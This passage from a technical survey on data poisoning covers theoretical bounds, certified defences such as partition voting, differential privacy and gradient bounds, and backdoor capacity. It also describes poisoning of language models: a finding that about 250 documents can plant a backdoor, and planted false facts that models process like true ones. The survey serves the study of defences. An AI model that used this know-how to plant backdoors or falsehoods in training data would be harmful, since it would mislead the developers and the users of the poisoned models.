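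For a general class, Chornomaz and colleagues choose a function h from a finite list of m candidates with probability proportional to

exp(−t · L(h)), where t = √(log m / η)

and L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. An attacker who changes a fraction η of the sample can change each L(h) by at most η, and so can change the probability of choosing h by a factor of at most exp(2tη). With two candidates and η = 0.1 percent, t is about 26 and no probability can change by more than about 5 percent of its value. Yet the learner still discriminates: a function with a training error 10 percentage points higher than its rival's is about 14 times less likely to be chosen. The same formula is a standard tool in differential privacy, which also requires that no few training examples have much influence on the output.

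Chornomaz and colleagues show how a randomised learner can resist an attacker who sees its random choices in advance, even though knowing them makes the learner effectively deterministic. The learner draws one random number r between 0 and 1, and predicts heads if r is below the probability that the original randomised learner would have predicted heads. Suppose the best attack lowers that probability from 60 to 57 percent. An attacker who knows r then succeeds only if r falls between 0.57 and 0.60, which happens 3 percent of the time. A deterministic majority vote has a publicly known switching point, so an attacker can choose a coin that sits exactly on it. Here the coin is already fixed when the learner draws its switching point. The protection would therefore be weaker against an attacker who first saw r and then searched for a convenient target.

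### Poison with correct labels

All these attacks put false labels into the data. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies the realisable case with an attacker who can add any number of examples, provided they are correctly labelled. If the learner makes no training errors, its overall error rate stays low under this attack, because extra correct examples cannot raise it much. But the attacker may still be able to choose where the remaining errors fall.

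Whether an attacker can cause a chosen error using only correctly labeled examples can depend entirely on the learning method. Suppose a filter scores emails from 0 to 1 and marks those in a single interval of scores as spam, but no email is actually spam. One learner returns the smallest interval that fits the data, which is empty, so no correctly labeled example can cause an error. Another returns the largest interval that fits, which is the widest gap between the scores of legitimate emails in the training set. The attacker adds legitimate emails everywhere except around the target's score, until the target sits in the widest gap and the filter blocks it. Both learners make no training errors and have similar guarantees without an attack. With n training examples, however, at most about 1/n of inputs are open to attack under the first learner, whatever the true interval, while the share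 can be 100 percent under the second.

Blum and colleagues extend the cautious approach to every class in which the overlap of two allowed regions is also an allowed region. The learner marks an input positive only if every function in the class that fits the data does so. Additional correct examples can then only enlarge the positive region towards the true one, so they never cause new errors.

In two or more dimensions, no learner for linear classifiers, which separate classes with a straight boundary, can resist unlimited clean-label poison if honest data can lie arbitrarily close to that boundary. A gap between the two classes makes resistance possible, but the number of examples required grows exponentially with the dimension. Support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from both classes, need exponentially many examples even when the gap is large and the attacker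 can add only one example.

Every class of finite VC dimension d becomes learnable again if the attacker can add at most t examples. Blum and colleagues show that about dt/ε honest examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to keep the share of attackable inputs below ε, and that some classes need that many. So with n honest examples, the attackable share is about dt/n. When t is much smaller than n, t/n is nearly the poison fraction η, which gives the same dη rate as before. Requiring correct labels therefore protects some classes completely but does not improve the worst case against an attacker who can add only a limited number of examples.

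### Predictions with a guarantee of correctness

The learners discussed so far must always answer. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that gives a fraction with each answer and guarantees that the answer is correct unless the attacker changed more than that fraction of the training data. This is stronger than guaranteeing that poisoning won't change the answer, because a filter that always answers "not spam" also meets that guarantee.

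The method fits the training data twice. Suppose there are 10,000 training emails. The best function that calls the new email spam makes 40 training errors, and the best one that calls it legitimate makes 260. If the email were really legitimate, the true function would make at least 260 training errors, and the attacker must have caused all of them. So the prediction "spam" is correct as long as the attacker changed at most 259 emails. When both fits are equally good, the learner abstains.

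Balcan and colleagues also prove that no method can give such guarantees for more inputs than this one does. For example, suppose two functions disagree on the new email and on 200 of the 10,000 training emails, and an attacker can change 100 labels. If the attacker relabels half of the disputed emails, the resulting data could have come from the first function with 100 labels changed or from the second with the other 100 changed. Any answer a learner gave for the new email would be wrong in one of these cases, so no learner can guarantee a correct one.

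The guaranteed region can still be large. For linear boundaries in nine dimensions, with data spread evenly over a ball and 1 percent of it poisoned, Balcan and colleagues calculate that the learner can guarantee its predictions on over 80 percent of inputs. On the rest, an attacker may be able to force it to abstain. An abstention would defeat the loan applicant if a person then reviewed his application, but it may be enough for an attacker who only wants a competitor's message held back.

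The guarantee assumes that some function in the class makes no errors on honest data, which a user can rarely check. If this assumption fails, an attacker can make a confident answer wrong, but Balcan and colleagues show that this can happen only on inputs that every low-error function in the class would also get wrong.

### From worst cases to actual tasks

The lower bounds show only that some tasks are hard. The dη bound relies on many rare kinds of input whose labels are unrelated, and the √(dη) bound relies on labels that are close to coin tosses. Gao and colleagues studied an easier task, in which the data are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and a flat boundary through the centre separates the classes. The learner returns the boundary with the fewest training errors. To change its answer on a point, the attacker has to alter the data so that a boundary that misclassifies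 the point has the fewest errors, which takes more changes the further the point lies from the true boundary. With enough data, the adversarial risk is at most about 5√d·η. For d = 10 and 0.1 percent poison, that is 1.6 percent, far below the 42 percent that the general theorem guarantees. But in high dimensions most of a sphere lies close to any boundary through its centre, and the poison fraction that a learner can tolerate falls in proportion to 1/√d.

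Knowing the target helps the attacker a great deal. Gao and colleagues cite an older result that a learner can hold an attacker with no particular target to an error of order η, without the factor d. Such an attacker has to divide the budget among all the inputs that might come up. Knowing the training set helps less. In the coin argument, the attacker uses only the target and the distribution, and shifts the distribution before the learner draws its sample.

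All the theorems concern a choice between two labels. A prompt to a language model has many acceptable continuations, so "error" would need a new definition before the rates could apply to text generation. Even for ordinary classifiers, a large VC dimension d can make the upper bound on the probability of error useless. If d is a million and η is 0.1 percent, dη is 1,000, but a probability can never exceed 1.

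The lower bounds hold even for learners with unlimited computing power, so faster machines cannot remove them. However, the learners that reach the best rates may need too much computation to be practical. For d = 10 and η = 0.1 percent, Chornomaz and colleagues' method builds its list of candidate functions from about 50 training examples, and their bound on the length of that list is roughly 200 billion.

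## Learning methods with guarantees against poisoning, and their cost

The majority votes behind several of these theorems also work as a practical defence for neural networks. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe the standard version:

1. Compute a number from each training example's own content, such as the sum of its pixel values. The remainder after dividing by k assigns the example to one of k parts.
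2. Train one model on each part, with fixed random seeds and a fixed ordering of the examples.
3. Let the k models vote on each new input. The label with the most votes wins, and a fixed rule settles ties.

Each example is assigned to a part based only on the example itself, so inserting one example changes only one part. Training is deterministic, so the models trained on the other parts come out exactly as before. If the developer instead assigned examples to the parts in rotation, one example inserted at the front would push every later one into a different part and change all k models.

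One inserted or removed example can therefore switch at most one vote, so the rule for nearest neighbours carries over, with an adjustment for ties. If the winning label has a votes and a rival has b, the prediction cannot change under up to

r = ⌊(a − b − t)/2⌋

insertions and removals, where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would lose one. With several rivals, the smallest r counts. If 34 of 50 models vote "cat", 10 vote "dog" and the other 6 are scattered, the gap is 24, so the answer "cat" survives 12 changes if ties go to "cat" and 11 if they go to "dog". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since it amounts to removing one example and inserting another, possibly in a different part.

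A developer can compute r from data that may already contain poison. If the collected data differ from the clean data by at most r examples, training on either gives the same answer. This guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger alone does not mislead models trained on clean data. But the guarantee is only that poison did not change the answer, which may still be wrong.

### Guarantees and accuracy on images

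Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, measured the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and protects against a given number of changes. As with adversarial risk, the attacker may prepare a different poisoned training set for each test image. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic sign images in 43 classes.

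| Data set | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Correct and protected against 10 changes | Correct and protected against more changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% against 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% against 20 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 88.8% | 74.2% | 14.3% against 24 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.6% | 38.2% | 17.2% against 25 |

Networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 routinely exceed 90 percent accuracy, so even splitting the data into 50 parts lowers accuracy a lot. With 250 parts, each model is trained on only 200 images and is right 35 percent of the time on average. Having the models vote raises accuracy to 56 percent.

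More parts raise the highest possible r, which is about k/2, but they also make the models less accurate and less likely to agree. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts lowers accuracy by 14 points and nearly doubles the share of images protected against 20 changes. On GTSRB, going from 50 to 100 parts lowers accuracy by 33 points and halves the share protected against 10 changes. The 100 models protect slightly more images than the 50 only when the number of changes is near the limit of what 50 models can guarantee.

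Protection reduces accuracy much less for handwritten digits. With the MNIST training set split into 1,200 parts of about 50 images each, the vote was still 95.8 percent accurate, and 61.8 percent of test images were classified correctly with a guarantee against 400 changes to the training data.

Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation gets a better guarantee by using each example more than once. It divides the data into kd small parts, copies each part into d overlapping training sets and trains kd models. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data and each example still reaches 1/k of the models, but the developer can now check how the models that share an example voted.

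If k = 3 and d = 3, a plain vote uses three models. One poisoned example can switch one of them from "cat" to "dog", which cuts the lead of "cat" over "dog" by two votes out of three. Finite Aggregation uses nine models, and one poisoned example can affect three of them. If those three currently vote "cat", "dog" and "bird", making them all vote "dog" cuts the lead by two, zero and one votes respectively. The total is three votes out of nine, which is proportionally half the reduction in the plain vote.

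The gains in the experiments were modest. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, the share protected against 10 changes rose from 46.4 to 50.3 percent. The largest gain on GTSRB was 4.8 percentage points. Clean accuracy barely changed, but the developer had to train 32 times as many models.

The loss of accuracy from splitting the data is clearer on a harder task. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used ImageNet64, which has 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. A single network put the right class first for 52.5 percent of test images. With a vote of three networks, which can guarantee an answer against at most one changed image, accuracy was 35.9 percent, about a third lower. With a vote of sixteen, which can guarantee an answer against at most eight changed images, it was 18.3 percent.

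Smaller training sets explain most of this loss. Wang and Feizi made each network in the vote narrower to save computation, but narrowing alone reduced accuracy only slightly. A network half as wide as the baseline scored 50.7 percent when trained on all the data, while a vote of four such networks, each trained on a quarter of the data, scored 32.1 percent. Part of the drop may come from shorter training, since each network made the same number of passes over fewer images. Training all sixteen small networks was faster than training the single large one (2.9 hours against 5.3), but classifying the test images took six to eight times as long.

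Voting often helps even when there are more poisoned examples than the guarantee covers, because a model may need several of them to learn the attacker's pattern. When Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor with a large, visible trigger in 32 images, it succeeded 70 percent of the time against the single network and 23 percent against the vote of sixteen. With 384 poisoned images, or about 24 per model, voting made almost no difference. With a far less visible trigger and 1,281 poisoned images, voting reduced the success rate from 67 percent to below 1 percent. Unlike the guarantee, these results hold only for the attacks Wang and Feizi tried.

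### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A developer can split the training data into more parts if each model needs fewer examples. If 1,000 examples are enough for a reasonably accurate model, 50,000 examples can train 50 models, and their vote can withstand up to about 25 changes. Wang and colleagues conjecture that no learner can do much better, which they call the Lethal Dose Conjecture.

The formal version of the conjecture concerns one input at a time. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner classifies that input correctly with a fixed probability. Under the conjecture, for any plausible learner trained on N examples, an attacker who knows the clean distribution can reduce accuracy on that input to chance by inserting and removing, on average, at most order N/n examples. The restriction to plausible learners excludes those that ignore their data.

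The supporting argument compares two worlds, U and V, in which the target input has different correct labels. Their total variation distance δ is the largest difference between any event's probability in U and its probability in V. For example, if the worlds differ only in whether one kind of email, making up 0.1 percent of the mail, is spam or legitimate, then δ is 0.001.

Wang and colleagues prove that no test on n clean examples can tell two such worlds apart with an advantage of more than nδ, so a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples, here about a thousand. They also prove that an attacker can turn N examples from U into a perfect imitation of N examples from V by changing δN of them on average. With a million emails, that is about a thousand changes, or N/n.

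They then prove the conjecture for two artificial tasks at opposite extremes:

- In bijection uncovering, the inputs already fall into k perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to find out which of k labels belongs to which group. This resembles classification with a flawless feature extractor. The learner needs order k clean examples, and poisoning a fraction of order 1/k defeats it. Even with flawless features, then, a task with 1,000 classes can tolerate only about a thousandth of the data being poisoned.
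- In instance memorisation, there are m inputs whose labels have nothing to do with each other, so the learner can only remember what it has seen. It needs order m examples to have a good chance of seeing the target. The target makes up about N/m of the training set, and an attacker who relabels those copies wins.

The paper also analyses classes that form round Gaussian clouds around unknown centres. In this case, poisoning a fraction of order Δ/k of the data is enough, where k is the number of classes and Δ depends on how much closer the target lies to its own centre than to the next one. But the proof shows only that a learner needs at least order k/Δ clean examples. If it needs many more, N/n is smaller than the number of changes the attack uses, and the two sides of the conjecture no longer match.

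For example, suppose a coin lands heads 51 percent of the time and the learner has to name the likelier side. The learner needs about 1,100 tosses to be right 75 percent of the time, so for a million tosses N/n is about 900. But heads lead by about 20,000 in a million tosses, so a majority vote gives the right answer until the attacker changes about 10,000 heads to tails. This mismatch grows as the coin gets closer to fair, so no single constant makes the rule fit all such coins. The conjecture therefore cannot hold uniformly for noisy labels, where a learner can tolerate more poison than it allows. It remains plausible for tasks with clear labels, although Wang and Feizi still presented it as a conjecture in 2023.

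Where the conjecture holds, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A developer can then strengthen the defence by finding a learner that needs less data. This explains the gains from better augmentation described earlier. On CIFAR-10, the augmented models matched the old accuracy with half the data, which allowed twice as many parts, and on GTSRB they needed only a quarter to a third of the data.

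Conversely, a stronger defence should contain a more data-efficient learner. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifiers had tolerated much more poison than partition voting when low clean accuracy was acceptable. Wang and colleagues built a simple neighbour-based learner on the image features those classifiers used and trained one copy on each part of the training data. Voting among the copies then gave about the same protection as the nearest-neighbour defence. That defence's advantage had come from its features, which suit small amounts of data, and voting could use them too.

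### Voting with language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). They found that a successful attack takes nearly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the training set's size.

To guarantee the result of a single vote against 250 inserted documents, the winner must lead by at least 500 votes. Even if every model agrees, that requires 500 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, or 501 if the winner would lose a tie. Dividing 260 billion tokens by 500 leaves 0.52 billion per model, less than a tenth of what Souly and colleagues used for their smallest model. They trained their largest model on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 0.52 billion tokens suit a model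 of 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the model that the whole corpus would suit.

Assuming that all the models agree is also optimistic. If 60 percent of them prefer one token and 20 percent prefer another, the gap is only 40 percent of the votes. The developer then needs to split the training data into 1,250 parts of about 0.21 billion tokens each.

Training all these models would take little computation because the models and their data sets are small, but the models would be weak. Giving each of 500 models the full 260 billion tokens would take 130 trillion tokens of separate text. A larger corpus helps if the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, because the number of parts can then stay fixed too. A corpus of 13 trillion tokens would leave 26 billion per model, enough for about 1.3 billion parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The voting models would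 still be far weaker than a single model trained on the whole corpus.

Generated text raises a further problem because each token depends on those before it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that the guarantee for a later token assumes the preceding text is unchanged. If poison alters the first word, the models vote on the second in a different context. A guarantee for a whole sentence is therefore only as strong as the guarantee for the token with the closest vote.

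Many changes of wording do no harm, though, and a vote can be close merely because two openings are equally good. Ghitu and Wicker therefore separate stability, which means that no token changes, from validity, which means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 40 of 100 models vote for "You" as the first word, 35 vote for "To", and the other 25 scatter their votes, none of them for a certain harmful word. Three poisoned examples might be enough to replace "You" with "To". To make the harmful word win, the attacker has to change at least 25 votes, because that word must overtake both "You" and "To". Validity can therefore withstand much more poisoning than stability can.

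Ghitu and Wicker apply this mainly to later training stages, where the data sets are smaller and all the models can start from the same pretrained network. They certified the validity of an AI agent's calls to software tools against an attacker who could modify up to 0.5 percent of the data set. For training on human preferences, they certified stability over stretches of eight tokens. Against actual backdoor attacks, voting cut the success rate from 40–48 percent to below 6 percent. Generation is slow because every model must run for every token. Training only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. The method does not protect against poison in the pretraining data that the models share.

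### Differential privacy

A vote confines each example to one model. A developer can instead train on all the data and limit how far any single example can move the result. Differential privacy does this for a different purpose, to stop a model from revealing whose data it learned from. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set B of possible outcomes,

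Pr[M(D) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ B] + δ.

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, unrelated to the distance between worlds above. If δ is zero, changing R training examples can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(Rε). Suppose a privately trained spam filter calls a certain email legitimate in 90 percent of training runs and spam in 10 percent. "Legitimate" stays the majority answer as long as 0.1 · e^(Rε) is below one half. This holds for up to 16 poisoned examples if ε = 0.1, but only one if ε = 1. The guarantee applies to the majority answer over training runs, so the developer has to train many models to estimate that majority.

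The usual method is DP-SGD, a noisy version of standard neural-network training. At each step it picks a random batch, scales down any example's proposed weight change that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to the total. One poisoned example then has little effect compared with the noise, but several in the same batch can shift the weights in the same direction, so their possible combined effect grows with their number. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) identifies an error in a 2023 analysis by Liu and colleagues, which did not account for this growth. The new analysis treats every combination of added and removed examples separately and takes the worst case. Its guarantee is the best possible for a method that uses no information about the trained models except their vote shares.

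In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the noise was three times as large as one example's maximum contribution, each batch held about 128 of the 50,000 images, and training made eight passes over the data. At these settings the procedure behaves almost like adding Gaussian noise, and under that approximation an answer that 90 percent of training runs agree on survives about 26 added or removed images. In a partition vote of 100 models, a 90 percent majority would survive about 40. However, each of those models is trained on only a hundredth of the data, while each DP-SGD model can use all of it, so the two methods will not reach a 90 percent majority on the same test images.

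Partition voting is itself a kind of differential privacy. If a developer answers each query with one of k partition models chosen at random, an attacker who changes R examples can affect the answer only when the chosen model is one of the at most R models trained on those examples. In the definition above, this is ε = 0 and δ = R/k. *Provable Robustness* uses this link to combine either training method with random noise on the test input, so one guarantee covers both poisoned training data and a small trigger.

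### Bounding every model the attacker could produce

Another approach leaves the learning algorithm almost unchanged and calculates how much poisoned data could change the trained model. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) introduced this method for neural networks, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended it. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight instead of a single value. At every training step, it calculates the most that a given number of poisoned examples could raise or lower each weight, and widens the limits accordingly. If every set of weights within the final limits gives the same answer on an input, no permitted attack can change that answer.

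Computing these limits typically less than doubles training time, but they can be very loose. The algorithm assumes that the attacker does the worst to every weight at once, although the examples that would raise one weight most may barely affect another. In a small test with a ten-parameter model, 128 training points and one flipped label, the fast method produced limits with a total width of 340 in about two seconds. An exact calculation reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes. The fast limits also widen as training goes on, so they work best with large batches and few passes over the data.

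Sosnin and colleagues compared the fast method with partition voting on MNIST, against an attacker who flips labels. Partition voting took about 20 hours and used about 3,000 models, while the fast method took seconds. Partition voting gave the stronger guarantee at every number of flipped labels they tested.

The fast method did better when only a small part of the network was open to poison. Sosnin and colleagues took a network trained on retinal scans and retrained its final layer to recognise an additional disease. Each batch held 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. An attacker had to mislabel at least 600 scans per batch before the guaranteed accuracy fell to the level of the original network. Backdoors were much harder to rule out because the network was sensitive to small input changes. Even without any poison, changing each pixel by less than 1 percent of its range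 brought guaranteed accuracy below 50 percent.

### Random subsets and noise

Rose and Oprea (2026) combine voting with noise in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. They train thousands of models, each on a small random selection of the data, with noise added to the images and sometimes to the labels. They also add noise to the test image and take the models' majority answer. They assume the attacker can alter a limited number of training images, and the test image, each by a limited amount.

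To certify an answer, Rose and Oprea bound how much the attacker could shift the distribution of these noisy selections, using an f-divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. They compute a bound for selections containing no poisoned images, one, two and so on, and average these bounds, weighted by how likely each case is. They then find the worst vote shares that the average permits. If 2 percent of the data are poisoned, a random selection of 100 images contains two poisoned ones on average, and the noise partly hides the changes to those two. An earlier defence, RAB, also adds noise but trains every model on the whole data set, including all the poisoned data.

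On the task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, RAB could guarantee nothing useful once more than 0.5 percent of the training images were poisoned. The new method still guaranteed correct answers on over 45 percent of test images at 2 percent poison. This is a large improvement, but the guaranteed accuracy is still lower than that of a classifier that ignores its training data and always answers "1", which is right about half the time whatever the attacker does.

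The permitted alterations were also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit on MNIST amounts to turning one black pixel white. In tests without a trigger, when Rose and Oprea doubled the limit for the training images, the added noise gave almost no advantage over random selection alone. They trained 10,000 models on full MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

### Paying in accuracy or in trust

A learner can be accurate enough to be useful without being open to a handful of planted examples. On MNIST, for example, the voting method is over 95 percent accurate and provably protects most test images against hundreds of changes to the training set. On ImageNet64, none of the voting methods that Wang and Feizi tested comes close to the accuracy of the unprotected network, so it is still unknown whether a learner can be both that accurate and protected there.

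Developers can lose less accuracy by starting from a pretrained network, since each model then needs fewer examples. In the experiments of *Provable Robustness*, the private and partition models both started from a network trained on ImageNet. As with CLIP, the guarantees then assume that nobody poisoned the pretraining data. For a language model, that data is scraped text, which is often the data a developer has the least reason to trust.

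## Spare capacity and learning from rare examples

Voting and noise protect a model by limiting how much it can learn from a few examples. This limit reduces accuracy if an unprotected model uses that ability to handle rare but genuine inputs, but not if it uses the ability only to store patterns that honest data never contain.

### Room for a backdoor

Manoj and Blum measure how much room a class of functions has for patterns outside the honest data. They represent a trigger as a patch function, which adds the trigger to an input. The patch must not change the correct label, so spam with a small mark added is still spam.

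The memorisation capacity of a class is the number of extra rules that a learner could add to the correct classifier h* without affecting honest inputs. Take k sets of inputs that do not overlap. The class can memorise them if, for each of the 2ᵏ ways of giving every set a label, it contains a function that

- gives all the inputs in each set that set's label, and
- agrees with h* on honest inputs with probability 1.

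The capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. It cannot exceed the VC dimension, because picking one input from each set yields k inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only sets that a patch can produce, such as the set of all spam with the patch added.

They then prove two theorems about learners that minimise training errors: an attacker can plant a backdoor if the capacity is at least 1, and no attack meets their definition of success if it is 0. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

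Suppose a linear spam filter takes ten measurements of an email, multiplies each by a weight and labels the email spam if the total is positive. The tenth measurement is zero in all honest mail, and the totals for honest mail lie between −5 and 5. The attacker's mark sets the tenth measurement to 1. If the filter gives that measurement a weight of −10, every marked spam email has a total of −5 or less and is labelled legitimate. Totals for honest mail don't change, because its tenth measurement is zero. In general, if honest data fill only s of d dimensions, linear classifiers have a memorisation capacity of at least d − s.

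The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is of order

(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of marked inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the attack fails altogether. For the ten-measurement filter, whose VC dimension is 10, setting ε to 10 percent and δ to 5 percent gives about 130, times a constant that the theorem leaves open.

This formula does not include the number of honest examples, because the backdoored function fits any amount of honest mail perfectly. A function that fits enough marked emails will give the attacker's label to most new marked emails, by the same guarantee that normally lets learning generalize to new examples. That guarantee depends on the number of marked emails, not their share of the training set. The formula gives a number that is sufficient for the attack, but fewer marked emails may be enough.

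### Learners without room

Linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have no spare capacity if honest data fill the whole convex region that inputs can come from. Two such classifiers that agree on all honest data agree on every possible input, so the attacker has no unused weight to exploit. More flexible classes of classifier can have spare capacity even under these conditions. For example, if honest data fill a line segment, a classifier that can switch labels more often than the correct one does can mislabel a single point without measurable loss of accuracy.

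A capacity of zero does not protect inputs that are merely rare. An attack might tilt the boundary slightly, so that it misclassifies only one honest email in a million. Manoj and Blum's definition does not count this attack as successful because it requires the error on honest data to be arbitrarily small, but a real attacker would probably accept an error rate that low.

A learner can also leave some of its class's spare capacity unused. Suppose a gap of width 2γ separates honest spam from legitimate mail, and the trigger moves an email by at most γ. The learner accepts only boundaries that stay at least γ from the data on both sides. To fit the poison, a boundary would have to separate a spam email from its marked copy, which would require the two to be at least 2γ apart, but they are at most γ apart. With enough honest and poisoned examples, no permitted boundary fits them all, and the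 remaining training error reveals the contamination.

This counterexample shows that a backdoor can be removable even where the class has enough spare capacity to fit it. However, it works only if the developer knows the width of the gap, the gap holds for all honest data, and the trigger is small. If some honest data are mislabelled, some training error remains even without poison, so a small amount of poison would not stand out.

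### The argument from rare cases

The ten-measurement filter would be just as accurate on honest mail if it ignored the tenth measurement. But its training set contains a hundred emails in which that measurement is not zero, and they could be a rare kind of genuine email. This suggests that the weakness is the price of a useful ability:

1. Natural data contain many rare cases.
2. A learner can be accurate on rare cases only if it learns from few examples.
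3. A planted association can look just like a rare case.
4. So a learner that is accurate on rare cases also learns planted associations.

Manoj and Blum's capacity does not capture this argument, as they point out, because it concerns inputs outside the honest data.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) makes the case for learning from few examples. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles. In many collections of images and text, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare. Suppose there are 50,000 subpopulations, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the training set holds 50,000 examples. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation.

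Memorising the label of such a singleton is useful if its kind makes up about one in n inputs, because more of them will turn up later. It is almost useless if the kind is far rarer. A single example cannot reveal which is true, so an accurate learner has to memorise both. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ optimum + τ · (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong),

where τ is the average frequency of a kind that appears exactly once in the training set. In the example τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a learner that does not fit its singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is itself about 15 percent.

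The theorem applies only when the rest of the data does not reveal a singleton's label. If someone mislabels an example of a common kind, the other examples show the correct label, and memorising the wrong label can only do harm.

Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model predicts it after training on that example but probably would not have done so otherwise. Feldman and Zhang estimated this for neural networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), and found that the networks memorised outliers and mislabelled images, but also examples that significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. Results with differential privacy, which prevents a model from memorising individual labels, also suggest that memorising can improve accuracy. In an experiment Feldman cites, private training reduced accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on handwritten digits and from 92.8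 to 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers. Part of that loss may come from the noise that private training adds rather than from rare cases. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how far the theory applies to typical data sets, and notes that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

An attacker can exploit the same ability by planting a group of examples. If a learner labels each subpopulation using only that subpopulation's own examples, the attacker can control the label by adding a larger number of mislabelled ones. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports experiments in which the attacker added as many mislabelled examples as the chosen group had in the training set, an average of between about 40 and 180.

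| Task | Model | Accuracy without poison | Average accuracy lost in the five worst-hit groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Small network | 80.3% | 32.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Large network | 86.3% | 61.6 points |
| Gender from face photographs | Only last layer trained | 84.6% | 13.2 points |
| Gender from face photographs | All layers trained | 96.3% | 38.5 points |
| Film reviews | Only last layers trained | 88.9% | 2.9 points |
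| Film reviews | All layers trained | 91.3% | 12.9 points |

In all three tasks the more accurate model was also easier to poison, as the argument predicts. This does not prove the argument, because the models differ in more than accuracy and the worst-hit groups need not be the same ones. Gao and colleagues tried two standard techniques against overfitting, dropout and a penalty on large values, and neither helped against instance-targeted poisoning.

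### A true fact and a false one

The argument can also be applied to a language model. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, so suppose the training data contains 250 web pages that correctly state that a forgotten engineer came from Linz. Another 250 pages, planted by an attacker, falsely state that a different engineer came from Graz. Nothing else in the training data mentions either engineer, and the two sets of pages match in style, length and source.

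If the first statement were false and the second true, the training data would be the same, so no learner can reliably accept the true statement and reject the false one. It can learn both, or learn neither and miss everything that only 250 such pages mention. This is a price-of-accuracy weakness, and it follows from the same reasoning as the lower bound for rare kinds of email.

The symmetry breaks if other pages give the second engineer's true birthplace, but a model still may not favour the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the correct solution's share of the total probability that the model gave to the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones. A model with no preference would score 50 percent.

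The correct solution's share was 59 percent in a model with 86 million parameters when the errors were random, but between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at all four model sizes when the errors followed a consistent false rule. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 percent to the length of the solutions, so these models had no real preference between the correct and false solutions. With one other false rule, the correct solution's share was about 56 percent, which Krestnikov cannot explain. Still, an attacker who repeats one consistent falsehood avoids the randomness that made models favor the correct solution.

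A model can also come to process a planted falsehood internally much as it does a true fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in the model's internal activations while it answered. The signal was strong for other false facts, but for the planted one it was about as weak as for true facts. The experiment used forty times as many documents as the engineer example, so it does not show that 250 documents are enough to produce this effect.

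### How many exposures a rare fact needs

Whether a model would learn either engineer's birthplace from 250 pages depends heavily on the model and the rest of its training data. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained a model with about 40 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text mixed with biographies of 20,000 invented people. The model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. The share of facts it could recall rose from 20 percent at about 10 exposures to 80 percent at about 100.

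Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that models needed many more repetitions in a similar experiment. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies, although each appeared about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies after about 200 appearances each. In both cases the biographies made up 20 percent of the training text. Gu and colleagues argue that a well-trained model uses its limited capacity where it reduces prediction error most, and that each biography was too small a part of the text for storing it to reduce error enough. Each made up at most 0.6 of every million tokens, compared with about 6 for a biography that appeared 100 times in Lu and Zhang's data.

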